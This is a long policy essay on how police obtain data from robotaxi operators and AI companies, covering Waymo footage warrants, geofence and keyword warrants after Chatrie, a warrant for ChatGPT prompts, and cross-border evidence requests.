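In 2023 Bloomberg reported that police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, had served warrants for Waymo footage. Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her*, drawing on The Guardian, reports at least nine such warrants in total. That is few for two large urban areas, but the total includes only the warrants that reporters could find.

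Most people first saw such footage in April 2025, when Los Angeles police posted a clip from a passing Waymo on YouTube to ask for help identifying a driver who had hit a pedestrian and fled. They published it even though it was labelled "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information", according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. An operator that wants to control where its video ends up has to ask the detective or the judge for conditions before it sends the file.

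Two months later, people protesting against federal immigration raids in Los Angeles damaged at least six Waymos (Mathews, 2025, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*). Waymo suspended its downtown service and said it did not think anyone had singled out its cars. Jalopnik's *Los Angeles Protestors Torch Waymos In Anti-ICE Action* suggested that the cars' cameras may have been the reason for the damage, since police in a helicopter had told the crowd that they had everyone on camera and would come to their homes.

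Sources disagree about whether police used any robotaxi footage against the protesters. Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You’re Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* states that police had used it in protest investigations, always with a warrant or subpoena, but names no case. A year later, NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) found no evidence of this. NPR's account is more believable, because a prosecution that relied on such video would probably have left a court record. Waymo could help settle the matter, but it does not disclose how often it shares footage, according to Wired.

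### What Waymo has promised

After the protests, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company would "challenge, limit, or reject" requests without a valid legal basis, and Waymo says the same about overbroad requests. The promise allows for requests backed by "a warrant or court order", so it is not the warrant requirement that Gizmodo's headline described. Techdirt points out that many court orders require much less than probable cause. A 2703(d) order is one example. A detective who requested a rider's cabin video with one of these weaker orders could fairly argue that he had met Waymo's stated test.

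Waymo's privacy policy allows more disclosure than the rule its executives and spokespeople have stated. Under the policy, Waymo may disclose personal information to comply with "any applicable law, regulation, legal process, or governmental request", though another passage limits this to "enforceable" government requests. It may also disclose information to protect the rights, property or safety of Waymo, its customers or others. That wording would let Waymo send police a video of someone ramming one of its cars without any legal process. The company could also relax the stricter rule without changing the policy that riders accept.

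### The San Mateo stop

On the evening of July 6, 2026, two 15-year-olds were riding in a Waymo in San Mateo, south of San Francisco. Police say the teenagers were drinking and firing a toy gun from the car. According to Mehta's *When Your Self-driving Cab Calls the Cops on You*, it was reportedly a gel blaster, which shoots soft beads. Waymo's system flagged the behaviour, and a remote employee watching the live video called the police. The company then disabled the car in a nearby car park.

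Police had heard that someone was shooting a "firearm" from a moving vehicle and that the people inside might be drunk, spokesperson Jeanine Luna told NPR. Officers made what they call a high-risk stop, with guns drawn. Luna said the teenagers could have left the car before police arrived but did not. Police released them to their parents without arresting them. The department joked about the incident on Facebook, writing, "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!" Police said any charges would depend on the video from inside the car.

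Waymo needed no warrant to make that call, since nobody had demanded anything from it. Whether a company should make such a call is a separate question from how it should handle the video afterwards. Waymo's warrant rule does apply to the video, because the emergency ended once officers found a toy, and the video was then possible evidence of minor offences by two children. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told NPR that a car with nobody else in it feels private.

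The security expert Bruce Schneier compared the cameras to a taxi driver's glance in the rear-view mirror. The comparison is fair for the decision to intervene, because no taxi company would tolerate passengers shooting anything out of the window. But a driver who told the police about it would be describing a memory, which they could question, while Waymo has a recording of the whole ride, including whatever the teenagers said or did before anyone noticed the toy.

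The recording can also show whether the toy looked like a real gun and whether Waymo's employee described it accurately, and the teenagers' lawyers may want it as much as the police do. An operator that has called the police should therefore save the recording of the whole trip, not just the seconds that triggered the alert, and any recording of its call.

### The Phoenix hit-and-runs

In Phoenix, the complaint was that Waymo had given the police too little. The Phoenix Focal reported on an analysis of police records from Phoenix, Scottsdale, Chandler, Mesa and Tempe, the five cities in Waymo's local service area. Between September 2020 and December 2024, police recorded 88 crashes involving Waymos, and the other driver left the scene in 43 (49 percent). Per mile driven, a Waymo was 2.4 times as likely as a human driver in Maricopa County to be in a hit-and-run reported to police.

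The Focal attributes the work only to "local investigators". The work probably comes from Arizona's Family, a Phoenix television newsroom, which had earlier collected police reports on Waymo crashes from the same five cities.

Waymo praised the method but said the company may report crashes more consistently than the public does. That is a serious objection to the 2.4 figure, because many people never call the police about a scraped bumper. It also weakens the 49 percent figure, because two human drivers can swap details after a minor collision and leave no police record, while a company that reports every car that drives off gets all of those crashes recorded. Some of the 43 drivers may not have meant to flee. In 2022 a woman who had hit a Waymo in a Chandler car park walked up to it with her licence and registration, found nobody to give them to, and left.

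The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes four hit-and-run investigations in which the vehicle hit was a Waymo robotaxi equipped with cameras.

| Case | What happened | What police got from Waymo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler, 2023 | A driver hit a Waymo with two passengers, and one of them photographed the number plate | Nothing, after repeated requests for video | The case went inactive |
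| Tempe, 2023 | An SUV rear-ended a Waymo that had a safety driver aboard | Nothing, after two follow-up requests | Police suspended the case a month later |
| Mesa, 2024 | An SUV backed into a Waymo | A description of a silver Honda SUV | The officer closed the case on the spot |
| Phoenix, 2024 | A truck hit an empty Waymo, with no witnesses | Nothing at the scene, because the roadside specialist could not open the cameras | The file ends with the officer expecting video |

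The Chandler officers had the number plate but still needed the video. A plate leads to the car's owner, who can say that somebody else was driving, and a clear picture through the windscreen could show who was. In the last case, the specialist told the officer that the cameras "capture a lot" but that more senior people controlled the footage.

### Why the video never came

Camille Dredge, who runs Waymo's ride-hailing operations, said in 2025 that the company had footage but that "privacy is very important". Privacy is a good reason to withhold cabin video but a weak one to withhold exterior video. In a typical hit-and-run, the person with the most to lose from exterior video is the driver who damaged Waymo's property on a public road and fled. The company could have sent a short exterior clip, or just the number plate, without showing its passengers.

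A second explanation is that the officers never got a warrant. Waymo told the Focal that it generally requires a warrant or court order, and the Focal's accounts of the four cases mention only requests. The Chandler detective who got a warrant in 2019 had his video in two weeks, but he was investigating a life-threatening injury, and few officers would spend hours on a warrant for a dented door. This explanation fits the facts best, but it does not fully excuse Waymo, which could have told the officers in its first reply that it wanted a warrant. Waymo mentioned only privacy to the Mesa officer, and the Phoenix officer apparently left believing that the video was on its way.

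Others suspect that Waymo was protecting itself. Josh Kolsrud, a defence lawyer and former prosecutor, thinks it may be hiding some liability. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University who studies self-driving vehicles, points to phantom braking, in which a self-driving car brakes hard for something that isn't there. If that caused some of the rear-end collisions, the video would show it. Neither offered evidence, but an earlier case makes the suspicion somewhat plausible. Phoenix New Times reported that in 2020 a police officer blamed a rear-end collision on a Waymo's sudden stop, though the officer got the citation.

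The known cases fit this theory poorly. Phantom braking can't explain why Waymo would hold back video of an SUV reversing into its car in Mesa. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that had stopped for pedestrians. A second vehicle then hit him and drove off, and he died. A company afraid of questions about braking would have had reason to be guarded, but Waymo says it gave police the fleeing vehicle's number plate, according to Particle.news' *Motorcyclist Dies After Tempe Crash Involving Waymo Robotaxi and Hit-and-Run*. Withholding video from local police also doesn't keep it from federal regulators. In a 2026 investigation, NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, ordered Waymo to provide video of crashes starting 30 seconds before contact. Evidence that Waymo answers police faster when its car is plainly blameless would support the theory, but showing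 that would take far more than four cases.

Waymo may simply have had little to gain from prosecution. A large company can repair a door without a conviction, and it can use its own footage to pursue the other driver's insurer. Dredge said that Waymo's teams use the video to review such cases "when it makes sense". The representative in Mesa said he had no authority to decide whether to press charges. But when these cases were dropped, the police lost the chance to catch drivers who flee, and the two passengers in Chandler were victims as well.

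### Tesla, Cruise and delivery robots

Cruise, whose robotaxi service General Motors abandoned in 2024, had rules much like Waymo's. According to Cruise's *Cameras inside the car for safety and support*, the company put three wide-angle cameras on the cabin ceiling, let support staff watch live during calls, and recorded audio only during calls. It said it shared recordings with the authorities in "very limited circumstances".

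Privately owned Teslas are different because they save video from their exterior cameras to a drive that the owner controls. Police can ask the owner for the video, and the owner may agree on the spot. If police can't find the owner, they may try to seize the car. In 2024, police in Oakland, California, sought to tow Teslas that had been parked near crimes to search them for video. A bystander can thus temporarily lose the use of a car because its cameras might have recorded a crime. Tesla's own robotaxis are closer to Waymo's, since the company operates them and would receive the warrant.

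Police have received footage from a sidewalk delivery robot company in at least one case. Serve Robotics, which delivers food in Los Angeles, gave them footage of an attempt to steal one of its robots, and officers arrested two people. The company was the victim, and most shopkeepers would have shared footage in the same situation. No comparable case involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, seems to have drawn wide attention.

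### A rule for each kind of request

If someone hits a robotaxi and drives away, the operator should send police the exterior video without waiting for a warrant. The clip should start 30 seconds before contact, as in NHTSA's demand, and end when the other vehicle is out of sight. It would then include the robotaxi's own braking, so the operator couldn't show only the part that suits it. The operator should withhold cabin video unless the passengers agree or a judge orders its release. It should also save the clip automatically after every collision and give roadside staff a contact to pass on to the officer, which would have spared the Phoenix officer his wait. The operator should volunteer video only for crimes against itself and its passengers, which Waymo's privacy policy already permits. This limit reduces the risk that volunteering video once will make later requests harder to refuse.

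When a rider is the suspect, the operator should require a warrant that names the trip before it releases cabin video and audio, even if its own staff called the police. A subpoena can be enough for the name and payment details on the account, as it is at OpenAI. Police need to justify a request for the rider's other trips separately, because a year of trips can reveal a clinic, a church or a lover's address. Many riders also bring friends, who may have no account and have accepted no terms, so the operator should tell the officer who else is in the footage if it knows. The exception is continuing danger. If someone in the car is threatening another passenger, the operator should tell the police what its staff can see and settle any dispute over the recording later.

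A warrant should also be the default when the car recorded an incident it was not involved in, although the law may not require one. The people filmed have had no dealings with the operator, and nobody will object on their behalf. Getting a warrant takes a detective a few hours, which is a small burden when a pedestrian is in intensive care. A detective may not bother for a stolen bicycle, so some victims of minor crimes will go without evidence that a shopkeeper would have handed over. That is a real drawback, but without a warrant requirement, staff at a company whose cars film four million miles of road a week would decide case by case, over informal phone calls, which footage the police may see.

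The operator can narrow the request by camera as well as by time. Half an hour of footage from every camera on a Jaguar I-PACE comes to 14 and a half hours of video, while two minutes from the three cameras that faced the collision comes to six minutes. Waymo already blurs video for British passers-by, and it could also blur uninvolved faces for the police, then supply a clear version if the detective explains that one of them may be a witness. A request that names an area but no particular car forces the operator to search its whole fleet, and should be treated as strictly as any other bulk request. While still drafting the warrant, the detective can phone the operator and ask it to save the clip. The operator should agree at once, since saving the video doesn't disclose it to anyone.

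## Bulk requests that search everyone's records for a suspect

Police can ask a company for a known suspect's records, but when they have no suspect, they sometimes describe a place, a search term or a prompt and ask the company to search everyone's records and report who matches. Lawyers often call this kind of bulk request a reverse search. It exposes people whom nobody suspects, and it works only if the company can search across all its accounts.

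Most of the law on bulk requests comes from cases about geofence warrants, in which police ask a company to identify the devices that were in a given area at a given time.

### The credit union robbery

At about 4:50 p.m. on May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. He handed over a note demanding $100,000, pulled a gun and left on foot with $195,000. Witness accounts and security footage showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door and seemed to be talking on a phone. Police learned nothing more, and on June 14 they asked a magistrate for a warrant addressed to Google.

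At the time, Google ran a feature called Location History, which more than 500 million people had switched on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. The police drew a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union, an area of about seven hectares that included the church. Google and the officers then worked through three stages, which the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes in detail.

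| Stage | What Google disclosed | Period covered | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions of every device inside the circle, without names | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | 19 |
| 2 | Positions of selected devices inside and outside the circle, without names | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. Prosecutors' evidence later included a gun, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller, and his confession.

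If the robber's phone was among the 19, each remaining user had about a 5 percent chance of being the robber at the first stage, 11 percent at the second and 33 percent at the third. No judge checked the list between stages. The officers had told the magistrate only that they would "attempt to narrow down the list". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that they first asked for the extra data on all 19 devices, and cut the number to nine only because Google insisted. Those nine included three people whose movements led to homes, a school and a hospital.

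### What the Supreme Court decided

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the police had conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices. Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning.

The government had argued that the police did not need a warrant, because two hours of movements reveal little. Kagan replied that two hours can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer. The police also chose those two hours with hindsight, from a record that covered everything. She called the short window "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit" on its power.

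The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, which only about a third of Google's account holders had done. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompts people to turn it on and warns Android users that their devices will not "work correctly" otherwise. Almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires a similar choice, so if people gave up constitutional protection each time, very little on their phones would still be protected.

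Gorsuch would have asked whether the data was Chatrie's property, and he thought it was because Google's terms called it "your" information and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Chatbot users can generally export and delete their histories too, so his reasoning would easily apply to chat logs.

Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent, and Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joined parts of it. He thought Chatrie had given Google his data in exchange for a service, as a customer does with a bank, and that the search circle centred on a public place. Barrett added that she accepted *Carpenter*, the 2018 ruling on phone location records, but did not think it covered public movements that a person had voluntarily disclosed. Alito also asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Google search history, which he thought the third-party doctrine plainly left unprotected.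 The majority did not answer, though that question matters more to a chatbot company than anything the Court decided about location data.

The ruling restricts the police rather than the companies. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), a law firm's note for technology companies, concludes that a subpoena or a 2703(d) order can no longer compel companies to hand over phone location data. It adds that either may also be insufficient for other, equally sensitive non-content records. Under the ruling, police may still be able to obtain such data without a warrant in an emergency.

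### Can a geofence warrant ever be narrow enough?

The Court left the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to decide whether the Midlothian warrant was valid. The Fourth Circuit must consider whether each of the three stages had probable cause and enough particularity.

Whether a geofence warrant can be valid depends largely on which records count as the place searched. To find the 19 phones, Google had to search the records of everyone who had switched the feature on. If all those records count, no warrant could be valid, because police can't have probable cause for hundreds of millions of people. If only the records from inside the circle during that hour count, a geofence warrant is more like a warrant for one building.

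The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took the broader view of the search in *United States v. Smith* (2024), a case about the robbery of a mail driver in Mississippi. Google had searched 592 million accounts to answer the warrant. The court held that geofence warrants are always invalid because they are general warrants, the open-ended search orders that British officials used in colonial America and that the Fourth Amendment's framers meant to forbid. In February 2025 a federal magistrate judge in Mississippi relied on *Smith* in refusing to approve "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a particular cell tower.

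In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026), a Stanford law professor who supported the government in *Chatrie*, argued that limits on time and area can make a geofence warrant particular enough. He thought the first stage in Midlothian met that standard but was unsure about the second. Jackson thought the police had violated the Fourth Amendment in the second and third stages. Both had doubts about the point at which officers chose whom to follow without going back to the magistrate. A better warrant could fix this by requiring officers to return with the anonymous tracks and explain their choice. That would not satisfy the Fifth Circuit, which objects to the first stage.

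The Fourth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged it to find the warrant too broad. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported in October that the court had set the case for argument. Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing, since the UNC School of Government expects the courts to admit the evidence because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith.

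### Keyword warrants

A keyword warrant requires a search engine company to identify users who looked up a particular term. It is the closest precedent for chatbots because it covers what people typed rather than where they went.

In August 2020 arsonists set fire to a house on Truckee Street in Denver and killed five members of a family. Police asked Google who had searched for the address in the 15 days before the fire. Google refused to comply with the first two warrants, of October 1 and October 20, according to a defence motion published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. It answered the third with data on eight accounts, which led police to three teenagers. The day before that warrant, investigators were interrogating a different suspect. The defence cited this as a sign that police were searching speculatively, but a prosecutor could say that the Google data steered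 them away from the wrong man.

In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the state constitution protects the privacy of a person's search history. It also held that the Fourth Amendment applied because copying the history interfered with the defendant's possession of it. The court assumed that the warrant was defective because police had no probable cause about any individual, but it admitted the evidence because police had acted in good faith. It did not decide whether keyword warrants are valid in general. Several towns in Colorado have a Truckee Street, as do places in Arizona, California, Idaho and Nevada, so people looking for a different house could have matched the warrant. The EFF also notes that Google appears to log every search with an internet address, even when the user is not signed in.

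In 2016, a man in Pennsylvania abducted a woman from her home and raped her. State police asked Google for anyone who had searched for her name or address in the preceding week, according to The Star's *Google search technique used by police draws new legal challenge* (2024). Someone had looked up the address twice, hours before the attack, and police traced the searches to John Kurtz, according to TechSpot's summary of the opinion. The state's Supreme Court upheld the warrant in December 2025. Justice David Wecht's lead opinion compared Google to a bank or a phone company. He reasoned that using the internet is voluntary in a way that generating phone location data is not, according to Kim's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court (Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court)*.

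Only three of the seven justices said that Pennsylvanians have no right to privacy in their Google searches, as *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (Kerr, 2025) points out. A fourth would have agreed if she had needed to reach the question. Some accounts nonetheless took the decision to mean that there is no such right, including *Searching Can Get You Searched* (For The Defense, 2026), which says so of "unprotected" searches. The lead opinion also lost force six months later, when *Chatrie* rejected much the same argument about voluntary use. But Kagan's examples of private material that people keep on Google's servers were emails, documents, photographs and calendars, not search terms, so a judge could still go either way.

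A Nevada court may be among the first to choose. Google is contesting a warrant that Las Vegas police obtained in a homicide investigation for the data of people who had searched for specific keywords (Aldrete, 2026, *Google challenges Las Vegas police's warrant as an "illegal general warrant"*).

### How Google made itself unable to comply

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, by which time they made up more than a quarter of all its American warrants, according to BNN Bloomberg. The number probably grew because Google held the movements of hundreds of millions of people in a single database, detectives could search it without a suspect, and they could reuse the wording of one warrant in the next. Google had worked out the three-stage procedure with law enforcement officials to bring order to the demands, but the procedure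 also gave every police department a standard form to copy. Nobody has good figures on how often the warrants solved a crime.

In December 2023 Google announced that it would store users' Location History on their own devices, where they can still view it, instead of on its servers. The change was complete by July 2025, and Google told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

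The change closed the largest source, but others remain. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have all received geofence warrants, although Google was the only company known to have answered them. The UNC School of Government notes that the Starbucks app collects precise locations, so police could also try Starbucks. Google still holds search queries on its own servers, which is why it is now in court in Las Vegas.

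### The first known warrant for a ChatGPT prompt

In October 2025 Forbes reported on a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the person behind two ChatGPT prompts. A Homeland Security Investigations agent based in Maine had been talking undercover to the administrator of several dark-web sites that shared child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and sent the agent some prompts and replies that had nothing to do with the crime. In one prompt, he reportedly asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek.

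The government gave OpenAI the text and asked for the account's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet. Police have since arrested a suspect.

The warrant was much narrower than the dragnet that the coverage led people to fear, in which OpenAI would replace Google as the company that police ask to search everyone. Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* explains why. Police already had strong evidence against one particular person and lacked only his name. They had long, distinctive replies as well as the prompts. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so two people who ask the same question will almost never get the same long answer, and a full reply can identify a conversation about as reliably as a serial number. By contrast, someone who searches for a street address might be an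 arsonist, a party guest or a delivery driver.

The warrant was broader in the records it covered. Once OpenAI had found the account, the government also wanted the man's other conversations, and the usual objections to a warrant for "all records" apply to those. The case also supports the news publishers' allegation that OpenAI can search its logs for specific text.

OpenAI requires a request to identify the account unambiguously. A request that quotes two exact prompts and their replies probably meets that rule, but a demand for everyone who asked how to disable a certain alarm would not. Pfefferkorn wondered how the company would treat a reverse prompt warrant that matched several accounts, and OpenAI has not published an answer. She also worries that a prosecutor whose application is rejected by one judge can go to other judges until one approves it.

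### The arguments for and against bulk requests

Police turn to bulk requests when they have run out of other leads. WHYY's *Police are finding suspects based on their online searches* describes investigators using them to develop suspects in difficult cases. After more than three weeks, police in Midlothian had only a video of a man on a phone. In Pennsylvania, a rapist was at large. A bulk request can also intrude on fewer people than ordinary detective work, where officers knock on every door, question the victim's acquaintances and sometimes arrest the wrong person. No officer reads the records that don't match, and the matching records carry no names at the first stage. The search may also identify witnesses.

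Critics reply that the intrusion starts before anyone reads a result. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, offered a way to make that argument in *The Many Revolutions of Carpenter* (2019). He reads *Carpenter* as a test for whole databases, based on how revealing the records are, how much they cover, how many people they include, and whether anyone can avoid being in them. Under that test, it hardly matters that police leave with three names, because their ability to consult a file on nearly everybody needs limiting. Kagan makes a similar point in her *Chatrie* opinion, where she compares the location database to a "virtual panopticon".

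Ohm had warned in earlier work that probable cause restrains police less as companies keep more records. Bulk requests make the problem worse because police use them to develop suspicion, which they are supposed to have before they search. Brian Owsley, a former federal magistrate judge whom Pfefferkorn quotes, similarly objects that keyword warrants reverse the order of a traditional search.

These searches also match innocent people. In 2019 Zachary McCoy, who used an app to track his bike rides in Gainesville, Florida, rode past a house three times on the day it was burglarized. Police obtained a geofence warrant, and McCoy learned of it when Google wrote to say that it would release his data unless he went to court. His parents paid for a lawyer, and the police withdrew the demand. He could not have challenged it without Google's notice, and he had to prove his innocence even though only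 his location data connected him to the burglary.

The subject of a request matters too. Police could use a keyword or geofence warrant to find women seeking abortions in states that ban them, or everyone at a political rally. A search for an address hours before an attack there is strong evidence about who might be involved, but thousands of people will have asked about abortion pills or how to join a protest for lawful reasons, and their questions reveal what they were thinking.

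### Five hundred matching accounts

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and over 30 days one in two million of them typed a prompt similar to the one police are interested in. That makes 500 accounts. If the suspect's account is one of them and nothing else distinguishes it, each account has a 0.2 percent chance of being the suspect's, and a company that hands over all 500 names exposes 499 innocent people.

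Now suppose police also know that the crime took place in a metropolitan area where one in 200 users lives, and can show that the suspect typed the prompt within a particular hour. If innocent prompts are spread evenly across users and across the 720 hours of the month, far fewer of them will match the search.

| What the warrant specifies | Innocent accounts expected | Share of matches that belong to the suspect |
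|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 499 | 0.2% |
| Prompt and metropolitan area | 2.5 | 29% |
| Prompt and hour | 0.7 | 59% |
| Prompt, area and hour | 0.003 | 99.7% |

Even the last row isn't proof, because it depends on the assumptions. Police may be wrong that the suspect used this chatbot at all. If there is only a 30 percent chance that the suspect did, the share in the second row falls from 29 percent to about 11 percent, while the last row barely changes. When the police theory is wrong, a narrow request usually produces no match, but a broad one produces a match to somebody else.

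The more serious problem is that prompts cluster by time and place. When the local news reports a poisoning, people in the same city ask about the same poison in the same hour. If the story makes such questions a thousand times as common there, the last row contains 3.5 innocent accounts instead of almost none, and the suspect's share falls to 22 percent. A warrant for an hour before the crime became public would largely avoid this. Police should also have to say how closely a prompt must match the one they are searching for. If "similar" covers any paraphrase, and paraphrases are 20 times as common as close matches, the first row grows to about 10,000 accounts.

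A chatbot company usually estimates a user's location from their internet address, which can be disguised, and the estimate may be wrong by a whole city. That is far less precise than the 20 metres of Location History, so the area filter will sometimes exclude the right person.

In all four rows the company searches a billion users' conversations. The extra details reduce only the number of people police learn about, so the Fifth Circuit's objection in *Smith* would apply to the last row as much as the first. Someone who accepts Kerr's view would probably approve the last row and reject the first, because no court would call a 0.2 percent chance probable cause.

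### Two hours of robotaxi footage

A demand for robotaxi video can also become a bulk request, as the 2019 Chandler warrant for every Waymo in a square mile did.

Suppose police investigating a shooting at a junction ask for footage from every robotaxi that entered the surrounding square mile within two hours. If 40 cars did, each stayed for 15 minutes, and each had 29 cameras like Waymo's Jaguar, the request would cover 17,400 minutes of video. If each car filmed about 50 people a minute, the footage would include about 30,000 sightings of people, some of them repeats. A request for one minute of footage from one car would cover 29 minutes of video and about 50 people.

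| | Every car in two hours | One car for one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time covered | 600 minutes | 1 minute |
| Video from all cameras | 290 hours | 29 minutes |
| Sightings of people, with repeats | 30,000 | 50 |

A detective working eight hours a day, five days a week, would need more than seven weeks to watch the first set. In practice, police would run it through software that recognises faces and number plates, which would give them a partial record of who was in the neighbourhood that evening.

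The police seldom know which car to name, but the operator can find out without looking at any video. It presumably knows where its cars were, so its staff can check which ones came within sight of the junction in the two minutes around the shooting. With two such cars, the footage from the three cameras on each that faced the junction comes to 12 minutes. If it shows a blue van leaving to the north, police can go back to the judge and ask for footage from a car further up the road. This is staged disclosure like Google's, but with the advantage that the first stage reveals nothing about any bystander.

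*Chatrie* gives pedestrians less help than it gives phone users. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the surveillance in that case stayed on public roads, and a robotaxi's exterior cameras do too. But she was also troubled that police could look back at any place they chose, which helps the argument for protecting people from tracking by a whole fleet. A demand for the names of everyone who rode through the square mile, however, is effectively a geofence warrant, and the operator should expect a court to treat it as one.

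### What a company can do

A company can refuse a bulk request. Google refused the first two Denver warrants, so police had to return with another version, and OpenAI could rely on its rule that a request must identify the account. But a company can't simply ignore a warrant, as Twitter's $350,000 fine showed. After a refusal, police can narrow the demand or take the company to court. Refusing works best early, before officers have built their case on the data.

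A company can **demand staged disclosure**, in which it gives anonymous results first and names only for those that police can justify. This spared ten people in Midlothian from closer inspection, but police and Google settled the later stages between themselves. A company can insist on a new warrant for each stage, so that a judge makes the choice. It can also insist on reporting only the number of matches if there are more than, say, ten. If the count were 500, police would learn that the prompt is too common to be useful, and nobody would be identified. However, an orderly procedure leads to more requests, as Google's experience suggests.

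A company can challenge a bulk demand in court before it hands over any data, and this is one of the few challenges that can keep the data from police. Chatrie convinced a trial judge, and the defendants in *Smith* convinced an appeals court, that the warrants in their cases were invalid. The courts still admitted the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith, and Seymour lost for the same reason. A company that objects beforehand does not face that obstacle. It may also be the only party able to object, since the people in the database don't know about the demand. However, some courts limit a company's right to contest warrants for its users' data, as New York's did in the Facebook case, and a small developer may not be able to afford a legal fight like Google's current one in Las Vegas.

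Companies can build systems that cannot search across accounts, as Google did with location data. This is more dependable than a policy because the company has nothing to hand over. A chatbot developer could encrypt each user's history with a key that only the user's device holds, or delete old conversations on a short schedule.

Google's safety staff presumably had little use for everyone's location history, but a chatbot developer's staff need to search across accounts to find abusers. Suppose an extortion gang spreads its work over 40 accounts, none of which sends anything alarming by itself, and a victim forwards one of the messages. Staff may find all 40 accounts if they can search every conversation for a distinctive phrase from that message. Otherwise they will find only the account that sent it, if they can trace it.

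A developer can keep the ability to search across accounts but limit it, for example by letting staff search only the past 30 days or only conversations that a classifier has flagged, and by logging every search. Police could then demand the same searches but no broader ones. But a bulk request limited to flagged conversations would expose people whom the classifier had flagged by mistake more often than other innocent users.

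Courts have not settled whether they can make a company build a search tool it doesn't have. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order telling Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so no appeals court ruled. A developer that has no tool for searching across accounts can argue, as Apple did, that a court can't force it to write new software. A developer whose safety team already uses such a tool every day would have to argue instead that the search is illegal.

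## Requests from police in other countries

An American judge can issue a warrant ordering OpenAI or Amazon to hand over records, but a detective in Lyon or Vancouver has no such power over a company in California. The user, the police and the server may be in three different countries. In Europe, over half of all criminal investigations include a cross-border request for electronic evidence, according to Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges*.

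One country's law may also forbid a company to hand over data that another country demands. In 2024 Canada's federal police obtained an order for customer data that OVH, a French cloud company, held on servers in France, Britain and Australia. A French law from 1968 forbids companies to give business information to foreign investigators outside official channels. An Ontario judge upheld the order in September 2025, so OVH risked punishment in Canada if it refused and in France if it complied.

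American companies face a similar conflict. The Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosing users' communications has no exception for a foreign judge's warrant. If the Act covers chatbots, a US developer that sends a user's conversations directly to the French police breaks American law.

### Treaties, CLOUD Act agreements and voluntary answers

In a mutual legal assistance treaty, two governments agree to gather evidence for each other. A French request for chats held in California goes to the US Justice Department, and a federal prosecutor takes it to a judge, who issues a warrant if there is probable cause. The company answers that warrant like any other, and the data goes back to France through the two governments. This means a judge in the company's own country checks the demand, but the process is slow. According to *Ireland’s new law to implement the EU e-Evidence Package comes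 into force* (Morgan and Guard, 2026), requests to Ireland take ten months on average. If a request to the United States took as long, the 180 days for which OpenAI promises to preserve data would end about four months before the request was completed.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 offers a faster route. It added section 2523 to the US criminal code, which lets the US government sign agreements allowing a partner country's authorities to send orders directly to American companies. The companies can then comply without breaching the Stored Communications Act. The orders must concern serious crime, may not target Americans or anyone in the United States, and may not be used to restrict free speech. The agreement with Britain took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024. The Justice Department told Congress that Britain sent more than 20,000 orders in the first two years, nearly all for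 live interception. The United States has also held talks with Canada and the EU.

A company may also choose to obey a foreign order that does not bind it. Sachoulidou (2024), in *Cross-border access to electronic evidence in criminal matters*, describes how police who needed evidence from abroad began asking companies directly, creating an informal channel alongside the treaties. The Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosing non-content records apply only when the recipient is an American government body, so a US company can give foreign police a user's name and login times, but not the conversations.

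OpenAI reserves the right to answer requests from foreign police if the order would bind a company in the requesting country and disclosure is consistent with US law, international human rights norms and its own policies. Otherwise it directs the officer to make the request through a treaty, a CLOUD Act agreement or letters rogatory, which are formal requests from one country's courts to another's.

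Judge Corley's ruling leaves open whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. If courts conclude that it does not, US law would allow chatbot companies to voluntarily give foreign police whole conversations.

### How OpenAI assigns users to a legal system

OpenAI Ireland provides the service to users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland. OpenAI's US company provides it to nearly everyone else. Where a user lives therefore determines which company the police must approach, and usually which route they must take.

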